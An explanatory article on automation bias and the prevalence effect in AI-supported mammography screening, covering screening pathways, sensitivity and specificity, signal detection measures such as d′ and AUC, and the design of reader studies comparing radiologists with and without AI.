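# Automation bias and cancer prevalence in AI-supported mammography screening

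## How screening mammograms are read and where AI enters

Screening mammography uses X-rays to examine the breasts of women, most of whom have no symptoms, every few years to find cancers while they are still small. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 every two years, while England invites women from age 50 until their 71st birthday every three years. Fewer than one woman in a hundred is diagnosed with cancer in a screening round, so the people who read the images mostly see healthy breasts. Commercial AI systems that score how suspicious a mammogram looks are now used in this work, partly because many countries are short of radiologists.

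Two tendencies of human readers make it harder to judge what AI systems do. Readers sometimes follow the AI when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Their errors also differ depending on how common cancer is among the examinations they read, which is called the prevalence effect. Both tendencies affect the same few accuracy figures, which depend on how a screening programme handles each examination.

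### From four images to a diagnosis

A radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. Germany's process for reading them is fairly typical of Europe. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how two radiologists read the four images independently. If either flags the examination as suspicious, both readers discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus discussion. If it still seems suspicious after that, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Of the 461,818 women in the study, 11.8% had an examination that went to consensus, 4.2% were recalled, 1.0% had a biopsy and 0.6% had cancer, which works out to about 19 consensus discussions for every cancer found.

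Other countries handle the reading and consensus steps differently. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each examination. England requires two readers, but according to the national guidance, *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), the second reader may know what the first one decided. In England the consensus step is called arbitration, and a third reader or a small panel carries it out. Each service chooses which examinations go to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied two London centres. One arbitrated only disagreements and sent 3.9% of its examinations to arbitration, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall and sent 11.3%. Under either rule, arbitration can cancel a recall but cannot find a cancer that neither reader flagged.

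Recall starts the diagnostic stage. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* (2026), also from the English programme, prescribes further imaging (usually more mammography plus ultrasound), a clinical examination, and a needle biopsy if the abnormality warrants one. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. If a woman does have cancer, a pathologist confirms it from the biopsy tissue.

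Ruling cancer out is harder because women whose mammograms look normal don't get biopsies, so researchers wait to see whether cancer is diagnosed later. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, linked mammograms from the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm to the regional cancer registry. They counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within two years of the examination, and as healthy otherwise. This follow-up captures interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

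An interval cancer is not necessarily a reader's mistake. In England, there are about three for every 1,000 women screened, compared with about nine cancers found at screening. The national guidance, *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), estimates that 80% of women with interval cancers had no visible cancer on the earlier mammogram. Another 13% had changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them over, and 7% had a cancer that most readers would have caught.

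### Counting right and wrong decisions

The table below covers 10,000 women, 70 of whom have cancer. Its error rates come from the half of the Swedish MASAI trial that had ordinary double reading without AI, where sensitivity was 73.8% and specificity was 98.5% (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

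| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 52 | 149 | 201 |
| Not recalled | 18 | 9,781 | 9,799 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose examination the readers call positive, here 52 of 70, or 74%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose examination they call negative, here 9,781 of 9,930. The positive predictive value is the share of positive examinations that come from women with cancer, here 52 of 201, or 26%. Prevalence is the share of all examinations that come from women with cancer, here 0.7%. The cancers missed in the 18 women in the lower left cell will appear in the statistics as interval cancers.

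Because the two columns differ so much in size, one percentage point represents a very different number of women in each. Losing one point of specificity means recalling about 99 more healthy women, while losing one point of sensitivity means missing less than one more cancer. A trade-off between the two can therefore look lopsided in percentages but reasonable in numbers of women, or vice versa.

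The positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the same readers read an enriched set, a test set with a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. If half of 10,000 examinations came from women with cancer, the readers would call 3,690 cancers and 75 healthy women positive, and the positive predictive value would rise from 26% to 98%. If sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence in a real experiment, the readers have changed their behaviour or the cases differ in difficulty.

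Published figures are hard to compare because researchers follow women for different lengths of time and measure accuracy at different points in the pathway. Warren and colleagues report a sensitivity of 48.0% for ordinary human double reading, much lower than 73.8%, but they followed women for 39 months and counted cancers found at the next screening round, three years later, as cancers that the first round could have caught. At the two London centres, specificity was 93.6% and 88.8% before arbitration and 96.4% and 96.6% after it, so the large difference between the centres' individual readers had almost disappeared from the results sent to women.

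Readers often grade their suspicion as well as saying yes or no. The usual scale is BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) attaches a likelihood of cancer to each category:

| Category | Meaning | Likelihood of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
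| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Repeat imaging at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |

Readers can also assess an examination as "incomplete" if they need more images or have to see earlier mammograms first, and category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed. Category 4 is so wide that the ACR splits it at a 10% and a 50% likelihood of cancer. Researchers follow the scale only loosely in experiments. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, for example, had their readers use a similar scale from 1 to 5, and the flagged examinations in their data include those graded 3, which would not lead to a biopsy in American practice.

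### What the AI shows

A mammography AI scores how suspicious each examination is and, in most products, marks the suspicious areas in the images. The system that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used, Lunit's Insight MMG, scores findings from 0 to 100 and gives the examination the highest score from any of its four images. They used a threshold of 40 for a positive result, a value that an earlier study had chosen so that the AI would match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. But the marks appeared from a score of 10 upwards. An examination scoring 25 would therefore count as negative and still have a mark on a suspicious spot, and the reader would have to decide whether to follow the mark or the negative result.

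Researchers choose the score at which an AI read counts as positive, and this threshold can differ between studies of the same product. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) review 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, including two that used slightly different versions of Insight MMG. A Swedish study set the threshold at 53.4, while a Turkish study used 30.44, a value tuned afterwards on its own test data. A "positive AI read" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and what it was chosen to match.

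### Three places for AI in the pathway

AI can act as an independent reader, taking the seat of one of the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist reads without seeing the AI's result, and a disagreement normally goes to human arbitration. Sossavi and colleagues also describe a leaner version in which either vote is enough for a recall. People first meet the AI's opinion in the arbitration room, where they can defer to it or throw it out. (In the London study they threw out a good many flags that were correct.)

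The second use is triage, in which AI scores determine how each examination is read. Some schemes give the lowest-scoring examinations a normal result without human reading; in the studies Sossavi and colleagues collected, this applied to between 20% and 70% of examinations. Some schemes also recall the highest-scoring women automatically. The MASAI trial was more cautious, and radiologists read every examination. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's AI scored examinations from 1 to 10, with one radiologist reading those that scored up to 9 and two reading those that scored 10. If the scores are accurate, triage gives radiologists one list with many more cancers than an ordinary screening population and another with very few.

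In the third use, concurrent AI support, the radiologist makes every decision but sees the AI's scores or marks while deciding, so the AI can influence those decisions.

Real programmes combine these approaches. MASAI used triage together with marks on the higher-scoring examinations, and radiologists were asked to look without the marks first. The German system that Eisemann and colleagues studied tags the least suspicious examinations as normal in the worklist before anyone opens them, so the tag can influence the reading from the start. The system also has a "safety net" alert, which appears only after a radiologist has judged an examination unsuspicious that the AI rates highly suspicious. The alert suggests a location, and the radiologist must accept or reject it.

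### Automation bias and the prevalence effect

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when one's own evidence contradicts it. The idea comes largely from aviation research. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguished errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the aid failed to detect it, from errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary signs. In mammography, a reader makes an omission error by missing a cancer because the AI missed it. In the typical case described by Conti and colleagues, the AI marks nothing on a busy day, the radiologist signs the examination off quickly, and a small spiky mass goes unseen. A reader makes a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because the AI wrongly marked something.

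One kind of error falls between the two. A radiologist notices a faint distortion but dismisses it because the AI score is low, and a cancer is missed. Screening studies count this as an omission, even though the radiologist saw the lesion. It probably needs a different remedy from cases where the radiologist did not look.

A mistake shared by the AI and the reader is not always automation bias, because some cancers are so faint that the reader would have missed them anyway. To isolate the effect of an imperfect aid, Skitka compared people who had one with people who had none. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, her student volunteers missed an average of 2.44 with the aid and 0.18 without it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concluded that experts are also susceptible and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation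 bias.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also distinguish two ways AI can affect a reader's decisions. It can draw the reader towards its own operating point, the pair of sensitivity and specificity at which it works. Missed cancers and false alarms then change in opposite directions, and the result may be welcome. Over-reliance can instead add whatever kinds of mistakes the AI makes, which makes the reading worse.

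The prevalence effect, which occurs even without AI, is the change in a reader's errors when cancers become rarer or more common among the images read. According to Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, when targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms, and the shift reverses when targets are very common. Cancers are rare in screening. Wolfe gives a rate of three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America, whereas a typical laboratory search task has a target in half its trials.

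If readers start to recall fewer women and miss more cancers, it may be because cancers have become rarer in their list or because an AI with a strict threshold has made them less willing to recall. The accuracy figures look the same in both cases, so the two causes are easy to confuse.

An enriched set makes this worse because its high cancer prevalence and the AI push readers in opposite directions. Readers who see a cancer in every second examination flag more readily, so their sensitivity rises and their specificity falls before any AI is involved. An AI with a threshold chosen for ordinary screening calls far fewer healthy women positive than these readers do, so readers who follow it move back towards the usual operating point of screening radiologists. The experiment then records a loss of sensitivity and a gain in specificity "due to AI", though much of that change may exist only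 because the enriched set had first shifted the readers away from that point. In ordinary screening, readers already work close to the AI's operating point, so the same system would shift them much less.

Enrichment also changes the mix of AI errors that a reader can copy. In ordinary screening, an AI working exactly at the operating point in the table of 10,000 women would miss 18 cancers and wrongly flag 149 healthy women, creating about eight opportunities for a commission error for every one for an omission error. In a set of the same size where half the women have cancer, it would miss 1,310 cancers and wrongly flag 75 healthy women, so opportunities for omission errors would outnumber those for commission errors by more than seventeen to one.

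## Telling a shifted threshold from poorer detection

A radiologist who starts missing more cancers may have begun to require stronger evidence before flagging an examination, or may have become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. A stricter threshold also spares some healthy women a recall, while poorer discrimination has no such benefit. Signal detection theory can be used to distinguish between the two changes.

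In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the disagreement seemed disturbing and mysterious until researchers discovered that it arose partly because radiologists used different thresholds.

### Two overlapping distributions

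The theory assumes that a single number can express how suspicious the reader finds each examination. Cancers tend to produce higher values than healthy breasts, but the values overlap because a dense patch of normal tissue can look worse than a faint tumour. Two overlapping bell curves on one axis of suspicion can represent these values, with healthy women on the left and women with cancer on the right. A vertical line marks the threshold, and the reader flags everything to the right of it. Sensitivity is the share of the cancer curve to the right of the line, and specificity is the share of the healthy curve to its left.

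In the simplest version, both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example in which one curve peaks at 0, the other at 2, and the threshold is 0.5. Sensitivity is then 93% and specificity 69%. If the reader moves the threshold to 1.5, sensitivity falls to 69% and specificity rises to 93%. The curves haven't moved, so the reader is as good at telling cancer from no cancer as before.

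Two numbers describe such a reader. The distance between the peaks, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discrimination. The distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks, c, measures how strict the reader is: a positive c means a reluctance to flag, a negative c a readiness to flag. Both follow from sensitivity and specificity:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

c = [z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)] / 2

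The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution (NORMSINV in Excel). It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first formula works because the threshold lies z(specificity) above the healthy peak and z(sensitivity) below the cancer peak, and these two distances add up to the gap between the peaks. Ordinary double reading in the MASAI trial had a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%, so d′ is 0.64 + 2.17 = 2.81 and c is 0.77, which means a strict threshold.

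Wolfe warns that "sensitivity" in the psychological literature usually means d′, not the share of cancers found.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

As a reader with a fixed d′ loosens the threshold from very strict to very lenient, sensitivity and the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) both rise. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The threshold sets the reader's position on the curve, which is itself determined by the reader's discrimination (d′).

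In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) give a mammography example in which one threshold yields 80% sensitivity with 20% false positives, and a more lenient one yields 95% with 50%. They leave readers to judge whether both points could lie on the same curve. The formula for d′ gives 1.68 for the first point and 1.64 for the second, so the points lie on nearly the same curve, and almost all of the difference between them comes from how strict the threshold is.

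The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes discrimination across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Shown one mammogram with cancer and one without, a reader with an AUC of 0.75 would pick the one with cancer 75% of the time. Under the equal-spread model, the AUC depends only on d′. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98.

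A yes-or-no decision gives only one point on the curve. To trace the rest, researchers ask radiologists to grade their suspicion, then treat each grade in turn as the threshold, so a five-point scale gives four points. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) did this during real screening in the Netherlands, in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*. Over four months in 2019, 21 radiologists made their usual decisions and also used a tablet to rate their suspicion from −100 to 100 for every examination. The 40,829 scores gave an AUC of 0.91, so a d′ of 2 is a reasonable round figure for a single screening radiologist.

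### Why prevalence ought to move the threshold

Suppose a reader wants to keep the total harm from mistakes as low as possible. For an examination with a given degree of suspicion, let the likelihood ratio be the height of the cancer curve at that point divided by the height of the healthy curve. If the prevalence is p, the odds that the woman has cancer are p/(1−p) times the likelihood ratio. Flagging is the better choice when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The best threshold therefore lies where the likelihood ratio equals a critical value, β:

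β = [(1−p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Each "cost" is the full difference between deciding wrongly and deciding rightly, which is why the version in Swets and colleagues adds the benefit of the correct decision to the cost of the wrong one. β is also the slope of the ROC curve at the reader's operating point. For two normal curves of equal spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the threshold is c × d′, a relation that follows from the formula in Collyer (1981), *The algebra and geometry of β*. Hence:

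ln β = ln{[(1−p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)}

c = ln β / d′

As p rises, β falls and the best threshold becomes more lenient. The table shows the result for a reader with a d′ of 2 who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A high-risk list would have a prevalence of 6% if an AI system put 60 of the 70 cancers among 10,000 women into the top tenth.

| Prevalence | β | c | Sensitivity | Specificity |
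|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1.42 | 0.17 | 80% | 88% |
| 6% | 0.16 | −0.93 | 97% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.01 | −2.30 | 99.9% | 10% |

In every row, the reader flags any woman whose chance of having cancer exceeds about 1%. A shadow that is equally common in breasts with and without cancer leaves a woman's chance of cancer equal to the prevalence, so the reader should not flag her in ordinary screening but should flag her in both lists with higher prevalence.

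The ratio of 100 is an assumption, but it falls within the range of 66 to 227 that *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography* (Abbey, Eckstein and Boone, 2013) gives for American screening. The paper's preferred value is 162. Its method infers the ratio from what radiologists do, assuming they already work at the best point on their ROC curve, so the estimates are more a description of practice than an independent valuation of a missed cancer.

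Dutch practice implies a much lower ratio of false flags to cancers. Van der Waal and colleagues predict that flagging five more examinations per 1,000 would find 0.14 more cancers, or about 35 false flags for each extra cancer. Flagging five fewer would miss 0.27 more cancers, avoiding about 18 false flags for each one missed. If Dutch radiologists have their threshold right, missing one cancer is as bad as somewhere between 18 and 35 false flags. At a ratio of 25, the reader in the table would have a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 97% in ordinary screening.

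The size of the predicted shift doesn't depend on the cost ratio, which cancels out when two prevalences are compared, as long as the reader values each outcome the same way at both. If prevalence rises from 0.7% to 50%, a reader with a d′ of 2 should become more lenient by about 2.5 standard deviations.

Radiologists shift their threshold much less than an ideal reader would. The best direct evidence is *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* (Gallas, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a set of experiments at the Medical University of South Carolina with mammograms of women with dense breasts. Each experiment had 20 radiologists, who learned roughly what mix of cases to expect. For digital mammograms, raising the prevalence from 10.6% to 45.6% raised sensitivity from 68% to 75% and lowered specificity from 61% to 53%, while the AUC barely changed (0.70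 and 0.71). d′ was 0.75 at both prevalences, and c fell from −0.09 to −0.30. With a d′ this low, an ideal reader would have lowered c by about 2.6, more than ten times as much.

The comparison is rough, because the sets contained different cases and the groups of readers were not identical. Misses and false alarms in the laboratory also had no consequences for anyone, so the radiologists had little reason to follow the formula. The ideal model still seems safe to use for the direction of a prevalence effect, but not for its size. Experiments in Boston and Pittsburgh also found that radiologists' decisions or ratings shifted with prevalence. Wolfe, who worked on the Boston experiments, regards the shifting threshold as an important part of the effect but not all of it.

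### What an AI system can do to a reader

Take a reader with a d′ of 2 who has become somewhat lenient in an enriched set. AI support could change this reader's figures in several ways:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 90% | 76% | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.92 |
| Threshold pulled towards a stricter AI | 79% | 88% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Poorer discrimination through copied errors | 85% | 67% | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
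| Better discrimination through useful information | 94% | 83% | 2.5 | −0.3 | 0.96 |
| Better discrimination and a stricter threshold | 77% | 96% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.96 |

When the AI shifts only the radiologist's threshold for recall, d′ does not change. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that a screening programme might deliberately use this kind of automation bias. If every radiologist moves towards the same AI operating point, a woman's chance of recall depends less on who reads her mammogram.

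Whether the shift in threshold does more good than harm depends on prevalence. In ordinary screening of 10,000 women, the shift in the second row of the table would cause 8 more missed cancers and 1,260 fewer false alarms, or 156 fewer for each additional missed cancer. That does more good than harm if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but slightly more harm than good at the American estimate of 162 times. In a set of 10,000 women where half have cancer, the same shift would cause 575 more missed cancers and 634 fewer false alarms.

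*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, contains a hidden assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The threshold that maximises the index is the best one in ordinary screening only if a miss is about 142 times as bad as a false alarm, and in a test set in which half the cases are cancers only if the two are equally bad. New screening methods often raise both detections and false positives. For such comparisons, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2009), in *An equivalent relative utility metric for evaluating screening mammography*, propose calculating how much a detection would have to be worth, relative to a correct negative, for the old and new methods to be equally good, so that researchers don't have to fix that value in advance.

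Over-reliance, the other kind of automation bias, lowers d′ when it does net harm. A reader who stops weighing the image and follows the AI ends up with the AI's discrimination. If the AI has a d′ of 1.5, the reader's d′ falls from 2 to 1.5, and misses and false alarms can both rise.

But if the AI has a d′ of 2.5, the same uncritical reader improves, while still copying every mistake the AI makes. A rise in d′ therefore doesn't rule out automation bias, because it means only that the AI's correct advice helped the reader more than its wrong advice hurt.

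The AI's information helps the reader most when the two err on different examinations. Suppose each has a d′ of 2 and the reader gives the AI's degree of suspicion the same weight as their own. If their errors are unrelated, the combined d′ is 2.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.3, and if both always err on the same images, it stays at 2.

Swets and colleagues describe an early case of a real gain. Six general radiologists judged whether visible abnormalities in 118 cases were malignant. Months later they judged them again, this time rating a checklist of features and seeing a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer, calculated from their ratings. Their AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-positive rate of 20%, their sensitivity rose from 67% to 80%. The computer's estimate alone reached an AUC of 0.85, so the radiologists were adding something to it. The checklist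 may also have helped by making them look at every feature. In a later study, the gain was only 0.02 over all 146 cases but 0.12 among the 56 hardest, so how useful an aid appears can depend largely on the choice of cases.

Real systems can do several of these things at once. In the last row of the table, the AI makes the reader both better at telling cancer from no cancer and stricter, and the reader misses 23% of cancers instead of 10%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw sensitivity fall and specificity rise when they added AI. That pattern could therefore come from a shifted threshold, either alone or together with better discrimination.

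### Where the measures mislead

The formulas for d′ and c assume that suspicion varies as much among women with cancer as among healthy women. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect, and it can't be tested from yes-or-no decisions. It fails badly in the Dutch data, where individual radiologists flagged 236 of the 315 readings with cancer and 685 of the 40,514 without. These rates give a d′ of 2.8, which under the assumption implies an AUC of 0.98, but the AUC from the radiologists' graded scores was 0.91. This is probably because cancers range from unmistakable to invisible, and the radiologists gave them scores across the whole scale.

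A cancer curve about 2.8 times as wide as the healthy curve would reproduce both Dutch figures. If such a reader became more lenient, so that specificity fell from 98% to 70%, sensitivity would rise from 75% to 89%. The equal-spread formula would then give a d′ of 1.8 instead of 2.8, although only the reader's threshold had changed. In studies of AI, readers who become more lenient in an enriched set will therefore appear to discriminate less well, and an AI that only makes them strict again will appear to improve their discrimination.

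Researchers can address this by collecting graded scores in every condition and comparing whole ROC curves. Plotting the z-values of sensitivity against those of the false-positive rate gives a roughly straight line, whose slope estimates the spread of scores for healthy women divided by the spread for women with cancer. If the slope is well below 1, a d′ based on one operating point is unreliable.

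Double reading adds another difficulty because a team has no single threshold. Suppose two radiologists each work at a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88%, and either can flag an examination. If their errors are unrelated, the pair has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 77%. Applying the formulas to the pair then gives a d′ of 2.5 and a lenient threshold, although each radiologist has a d′ of 2. If they always make the same errors, the pair performs no better than either radiologist alone. The team then discusses the flagged examinations to reach a consensus, usually applying a stricter threshold. Seeing an AI score during that discussion could make the team stricter without changing how anyone reads, and this could be detected only if the individual reads and the consensus decisions were recorded separately.

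Scoring each examination as a whole also hides which part of the image the reader flagged. Wolfe points out that a single image can contain a hit, a miss and a false alarm. A radiologist who flags a harmless shadow but misses a tumour elsewhere in the same breast is still credited with finding the cancer. Researchers can avoid this by having readers mark the location of each suspected cancer and using a version of the ROC curve that counts false marks.

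The AUC does not depend on the threshold, and it averages over parts of the curve where no screening radiologist operates. This makes it a stable measure for comparing equipment across test sets with different prevalence, as Gallas and colleagues found, but a poor guide to how many cancers a programme will miss. When the stricter AI shifted the threshold in the example above, the share of cancers missed rose from 10% to 21% while the AUC stayed at 0.92.

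## Designing a reader study of AI and prevalence

A researcher needs a fair number of cancers to measure sensitivity or to locate a reader's threshold, but cancers are rare in ordinary screening. At a prevalence of 0.7%, it takes about 14,300 examinations to collect 100 cancers. A radiologist spending 30 seconds on each would need 119 hours to read them once, and another 119 to read them again with AI. At a prevalence of 50%, 100 cancers require only 200 examinations, which take one hour and 40 minutes per reading.

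A trial in real screening divides the reading among many radiologists, but few organisations can pay for one. Gallas and colleagues took their images from an American trial that had enrolled 49,528 women to compare digital with film mammography, and consider a study of that size too expensive for a single manufacturer. Their five laboratory experiments each needed between about 2,400 and 6,900 readings.

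Most of the time saved comes from the first increases in prevalence above the screening level. At 10%, a set with 100 cancers has 1,000 examinations and takes a little over eight hours to read. Raising prevalence to 50% saves less than seven more hours per reading and takes radiologists much further from their normal conditions. For many studies, 10% is probably the better choice.

### Choosing the examinations

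The simplest method is to take every cancer diagnosed among the women screened in a certain period, including interval cancers, and add a random sample of the healthy women screened at the same clinics. The set then differs from ordinary screening in prevalence but not in the kinds of cancers or healthy breasts. This matters because, as Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) explain in *Systematic review*, places with many cancers often see more advanced disease, which raises sensitivity even if readers behave the same way. There is little evidence on such design choices. From 11,247 abstracts, they found 12 relevant studies. Three of these varied prevalence, and none of those three used mammograms.

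Researchers can also pick difficult examinations, because those that every reader gets right can't reveal a difference between two ways of reading. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on reader studies, calls this stress testing. Stress testing needs fewer cases, but it exaggerates the benefit of an AI that helps mainly with hard ones. Gallas and colleagues tried a set in which nearly all the healthy women had looked suspicious enough for further evaluation in the original trial. Specificity for digital mammograms was 41%, compared with 59% for a more ordinary mix at the same prevalence of about 26%. The AUC, which had hardly changed with prevalence, fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

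A third approach, which the FDA advises against, is to choose examinations because the AI got them wrong. Suppose an AI misses 20% of cancers. Radiologists using it miss 15 more of every 100 cancers the AI misses than they would alone, and 5 fewer of every 100 it marks correctly. In an ordinary set of 100 cancers, the AI causes three extra misses and prevents four, a slight benefit. If the AI missed half the cancers in the test set, the same behaviour produces a net increase of five misses per 100 cancers, which makes the AI look harmful.

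A study of automation bias needs many AI errors, but a random set of screening examinations contains few. One solution is to include extra examinations that the AI got wrong and then weight each examination by how common its type is in screening. But radiologists who see the AI fail on half of the cancers may stop trusting it, and weighting can't correct for that.

Researchers can check case selection by comparing the AI's sensitivity and specificity in the test set with its results in ordinary screening. An AI with a fixed threshold gives an examination the same score whatever else is in the list, so it has no prevalence effect. A clear difference in either measure therefore means that the cases are unusually easy or hard. The test set must exclude cases used to develop the AI, because they would make it look more accurate than it is.

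### What readers see and know

Screening radiologists normally compare new images with earlier ones, but many test sets leave the earlier ones out. In *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, Akwo, Trieu and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists read 72 examinations with and without earlier images. Sensitivity hardly changed for most types of cancer, but with only four to eight cancers of each type, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Their previous experiments had found that earlier images raised specificity without affecting sensitivity.

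In *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists*, Trieu, Borecky and colleagues (2023) found that sensitivity was 12.8% higher when radiologists had no earlier images than when they had earlier images from the same manufacturer's equipment. However, Akwo and colleagues point out that the radiologists were not always the same in the two conditions.

Leaving earlier images out of every condition keeps the comparison fair, but readers probably raise more false alarms without them. The AI can then remove more false alarms than it would in a clinic, so the study overstates its effect on specificity. Withholding a woman's age and medical history may have a similar effect.

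Researchers disagree about whether to tell readers how many cancers to expect. The FDA warns that readers who are "tipped off" that the case set is enriched with cancers may change how they read. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* told its study readers that about half of the 258 cases were malignant, arguing that hidden enrichment distorts their thresholds. Eight of the 12 studies that Boone and colleagues reviewed concealed the prevalence, but the review found no experiment up to March 2010 that compared concealing it with revealing it.

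Hiding the prevalence from readers probably works badly in a heavily enriched set. A radiologist who is used to one cancer in about 140 examinations will soon notice the difference, and each reader will then guess at the prevalence. A change in the share of examinations flagged between the first and last quarter of a randomly ordered list is a sign of this. Giving all readers the same accurate description of the set avoids some of the variation between their guesses. Gallas and colleagues described the prevalence and the mix of healthy women to their readers but gave no exact counts. Some researchers ask readers to judge an enriched set as if it were ordinary screening, but there is little reason to assume that people can do this.

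In screening, a radiologist may wait two years to hear about a missed cancer. If a study reveals the diagnosis after every examination, readers quickly learn how common cancer is and how often the AI errs. This feedback is useful for studying learning, but it makes the results a poor guide to behaviour in a clinic. If readers receive their scores between two sessions, any improvement in the second may come from the feedback. Unless learning is the subject, researchers should withhold diagnoses and scores until the last session is over.

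### Real and invented AI output

Real AI output contains realistic mistakes, but sometimes too few to study. False flags are especially scarce in an enriched set. An AI with a specificity of 98% would wrongly flag about two of 100 healthy women, and two examinations are not enough to estimate commission errors. To get 40 false flags without selecting for them, the researchers would need about 2,000 healthy women.

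If researchers invent the AI's output, they can give half the readers correct advice about an examination and the other half wrong advice about the same one, so a difference in errors can't come from the AI's mistakes falling on harder cases. But if the invented mistakes are implausible, such as missing an obvious tumour, readers will easily overrule them and the study will underestimate automation bias. Copying the kinds of mistakes that a commercial system makes reduces this risk. Researchers who present invented output as real also need ethical approval for the deception and should explain it to the readers afterwards.

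In either case, the overall error rate matters because readers notice it. If the AI is wrong in a third of examinations, readers are likely to distrust it and may follow it less towards the end of the list. A report should give the AI's error rates separately for cancers and for healthy women, along with the threshold for a positive result and the score at which marks appear. Readers also need to practise with the display on examinations from outside the test set, so that their early results don't reflect how quickly they learn the software.

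### Comparing readings with and without AI

In a sequential design, the radiologist records a decision without AI, then sees the AI's result and may change the decision. The design is quick, and the reader's ordinary inconsistency hardly affects the comparison because the two decisions are moments apart. The FDA gives it as an example for systems intended as a second look. The design is poorly suited to studying concurrent AI support, because a reader who has already committed to a judgement is probably harder to mislead.

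A sequential design can also exaggerate the AI's benefit. Readers spend extra time on each examination when the AI result appears, and they may take less care over their first decision if they know the result is coming. The FDA suggests showing the AI result for a random subset of examinations and not telling readers which ones until they have made their first decision.

Studies of concurrent AI support usually use a paired crossover design. Each radiologist reads half the examinations with AI and half without, then rereads them weeks later with the conditions swapped. Improvement through practice then affects both conditions equally. If everyone reads without AI first, as in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the study can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of AI support. Even with a crossover, readers may learn from the AI's marks in the first session and use that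 knowledge in the second. Researchers can look for this by comparing unaided readings from the first session with those from the second.

In a parallel-group design, some radiologists read with AI and others without. No one reads the same examination twice, so memory can't affect the results, and the AI can't influence later unaided readings. But radiologists differ widely, and in the experiments by Gallas and colleagues, individual readers' specificity ranged from below 10% to 80%. If specificity has a standard deviation of 15 points between readers, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of almost 7 points, even if the AI has no effect. This design therefore needs many more readers than a crossover.

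### Memory, order and ordinary inconsistency

A washout period between two readings of the same examination gives readers time to forget the first. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and says a longer period may be advisable. If readers remember their earlier answers and repeat them, the two conditions look too similar and the study underestimates the AI's effect. If they have thought about a case between readings, the second reading may be better.

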